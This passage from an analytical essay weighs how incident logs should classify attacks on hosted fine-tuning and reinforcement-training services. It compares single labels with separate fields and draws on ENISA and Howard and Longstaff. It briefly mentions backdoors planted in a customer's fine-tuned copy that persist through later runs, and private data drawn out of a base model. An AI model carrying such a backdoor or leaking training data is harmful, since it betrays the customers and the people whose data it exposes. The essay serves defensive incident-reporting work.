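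The six fields describe the run well but leave out where the leaked information came from. The field "who supplied the data" refers to the customer's file, so its answer would be "the customer", which a careless reader could take to mean that the customer's own data had leaked. The record needs a note that the leaked information came from the base model's earlier training, and it needs NIST's "privacy compromise" category of attacker goal to cover the personal details.

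### Repeated, mixed and unused runs

A customer may also start a run only to get the information the interface returns. The attack can then succeed even if nobody queries the copy.

A backdoor planted in a customer's copy of a model during a September run can still be there when the customer fine-tunes the copy again in October, even if the October training file looks clean. Labelling the October run "training" or "fine-tuning" would be correct, but an investigator would learn nothing about September from either label. "Deployment" is harder to apply because the base model is on sale to everyone, while the September copy is available to only one customer.

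Separate fields have the same difficulty unless the log has a rule for it. Without a rule, one provider might count two incidents here and another only one. The simplest rule is to make one record per run, name the model that run started from, and give both records the same incident number. "Is the base model live?" would then refer to the released model at the start of the chain. Howard and Longstaff's scheme also has separate levels for events, attacks and incidents, so one incident can contain several attacks.

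In a reinforcement run, the model learns from its own answers, so the log should allow both the customer and the model to be listed as sources of the data. A person who had to choose one might reasonably choose either.

It is also less clear when harm could first appear in a reinforcement run than in a supervised one. At each validation step, OpenAI's system measures the model's progress on a separate set of prompts and saves the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's scores for the customer to inspect. The customer can apparently read some of the unfinished model's answers before OpenAI has run its final safety tests. Automated screening of the prompts beforehand reduces the risk but doesn't show what the answers will contain. It is therefore safer to say that harm could first appear during a reinforcement run.

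"Training" is still a reasonable label for a reinforcement run, but it becomes less accurate when the customer queries the model for its own purposes partway through.

OpenAI allows this in a limited way, since a customer can use the screened snapshot from a paused job before resuming training. A customer who did this twice would have three periods of training, separated by two periods of using an unfinished version. Tinker and Loops allow far more frequent switches between training and use. A customer's program that made 1,000 updates and queried the model after every tenth would run 100 rounds of queries in a single session.

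No one would want to log each of those rounds separately. A single label has to leave out either the training or the queries. A fine-tuning stage doesn't fit either, because it is supposed to end before use begins. Separate fields can record that the computation includes both training and queries, and the date of the first query shows when harm became possible. They don't record the order of later events, so an investigator would still need the provider's detailed logs.

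Some copies never go into use, because they fail the post-training check or the customer loses interest. "Training" and "fine-tuning" are accurate for these. "Deployment" is accurate only for the base model and could suggest that the provider released a harmful copy when it had blocked one.

A blocked copy also raises the question of what counts as an incident. The classification ENISA recommends as a starting point separates attempted intrusions from successful ones. A log of hosted runs needs a similar distinction. Otherwise, a provider that tests every copy and blocks the bad ones could report more incidents than a provider that tests none, and so appear less safe.

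### Results

| Case | "Training" | "Deployment" | "Fine-tuning" | Separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data drawn from the base model | Describes the run but not the queries | Describes the queries but not the run | Names the method but not the leak | Work with a note on where the leaked data came from |
| Run started for the information returned | Describes the computation | Identifies the service involved | Fits | Work; harm is possible during the run |
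| Run on an earlier copy | Fits each run but hides the link | Unclear which model has to be live | Fits each run but hides the link | Work if records name the starting model |
| Reinforcement run | Fits | Fits only the base model | Fits | Work if the log allows two sources of data |
| Alternating training and queries | Leaves out the queries | Leaves out the training | Fits only if the stage can include use | Work, but lose the order of events |
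| Trained but never used | Fits | Could suggest that a harmful copy was released | Fits | Work; harm could "never" appear |

"Fine-tuning" is the best single label for these cases. It is wrong less often than "deployment", and it doesn't group hosted runs with attacks on a laboratory's pre-training. A provider that wants only one column, and excludes its own safety training from the category, could reasonably choose it.

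Separate fields can describe every case, though several cases need an extra rule or note. Adding fields helps only if each one has clear answers. Howard and Longstaff criticized Landwehr's taxonomy on similar grounds, finding that people could put a real attack into several of its categories even though it had three dimensions.

### Objections to separate fields

The most practical objection is that finer categories take more work. Trusted Introducer advises teams to keep to its main categories when they exchange information. Teams can use finer ones internally, but it questions whether they are "worth the extra analysis effort". ENISA's experience supports this caution. Its taxonomy had separate entries for viruses, worms, Trojans and spyware. By 2018, analysts found these so hard to tell apart that ENISA thought it more honest to call them all malicious code.

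Those entries depended on an analyst's judgement about the kind of program. A provider's records already contain several of the six fields, such as which account started the job, which model it began from and when the copy became available, so software could fill these in. Finding the source of the data usually takes an investigation, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer until someone has done one. The reply is less convincing for an outside researcher who compiles incidents from news reports, because they can't see the provider's records and would have to leave many fields blank.

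People may also fill in the fields inconsistently. If two people agree on each field 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across fields, they agree on all six in 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%, of cases. A single label with 90% agreement would look much more reliable.

But the two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. If two people disagree about who supplied the data, their other five answers are still usable, and a supervisor can see what to check. If one writes "training" and the other "deployment", they may agree on every fact about the run but have followed different rules for classifying it. The calculation is still a good reason to keep the number of fields small and to drop any that people fill in badly.

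Managers and journalists will also want a simple headline. *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII*, from CESNET, which operates the Czech academic network, notes that most incident statistics are used in reports and trend graphs, which don't need very detailed categories. A chart of six fields would be hard to read, while "attacks by stage" can be reported in one sentence.

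A provider can produce that sentence from the fields by publishing a rule. For example, it could count every incident in which parameters changed as a training incident and report 50% for the invented year. Someone who preferred the other rule could get 70% for deployment from the same records. The fields can't be recovered from a single label, because a log that contains only the word "training" doesn't show which of its ten incidents were hosted runs. Providers would still have to agree on a rule before anyone could compare their headlines, and separate fields don't show which rule is best.

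Fields can also go out of date. Howard and Longstaff's scheme was built from separate fields, and CESNET cites it as a rigid taxonomy that couldn't keep up with new kinds of incident. Two of the six fields are already awkward to fill in for services that alternate training and queries. ENISA's taxonomy has an "Other" class for incidents that fit nowhere else, and a growing number of entries there is a sign that the scheme needs revision. An "other" option in each of the six fields would also show which field needs revising.
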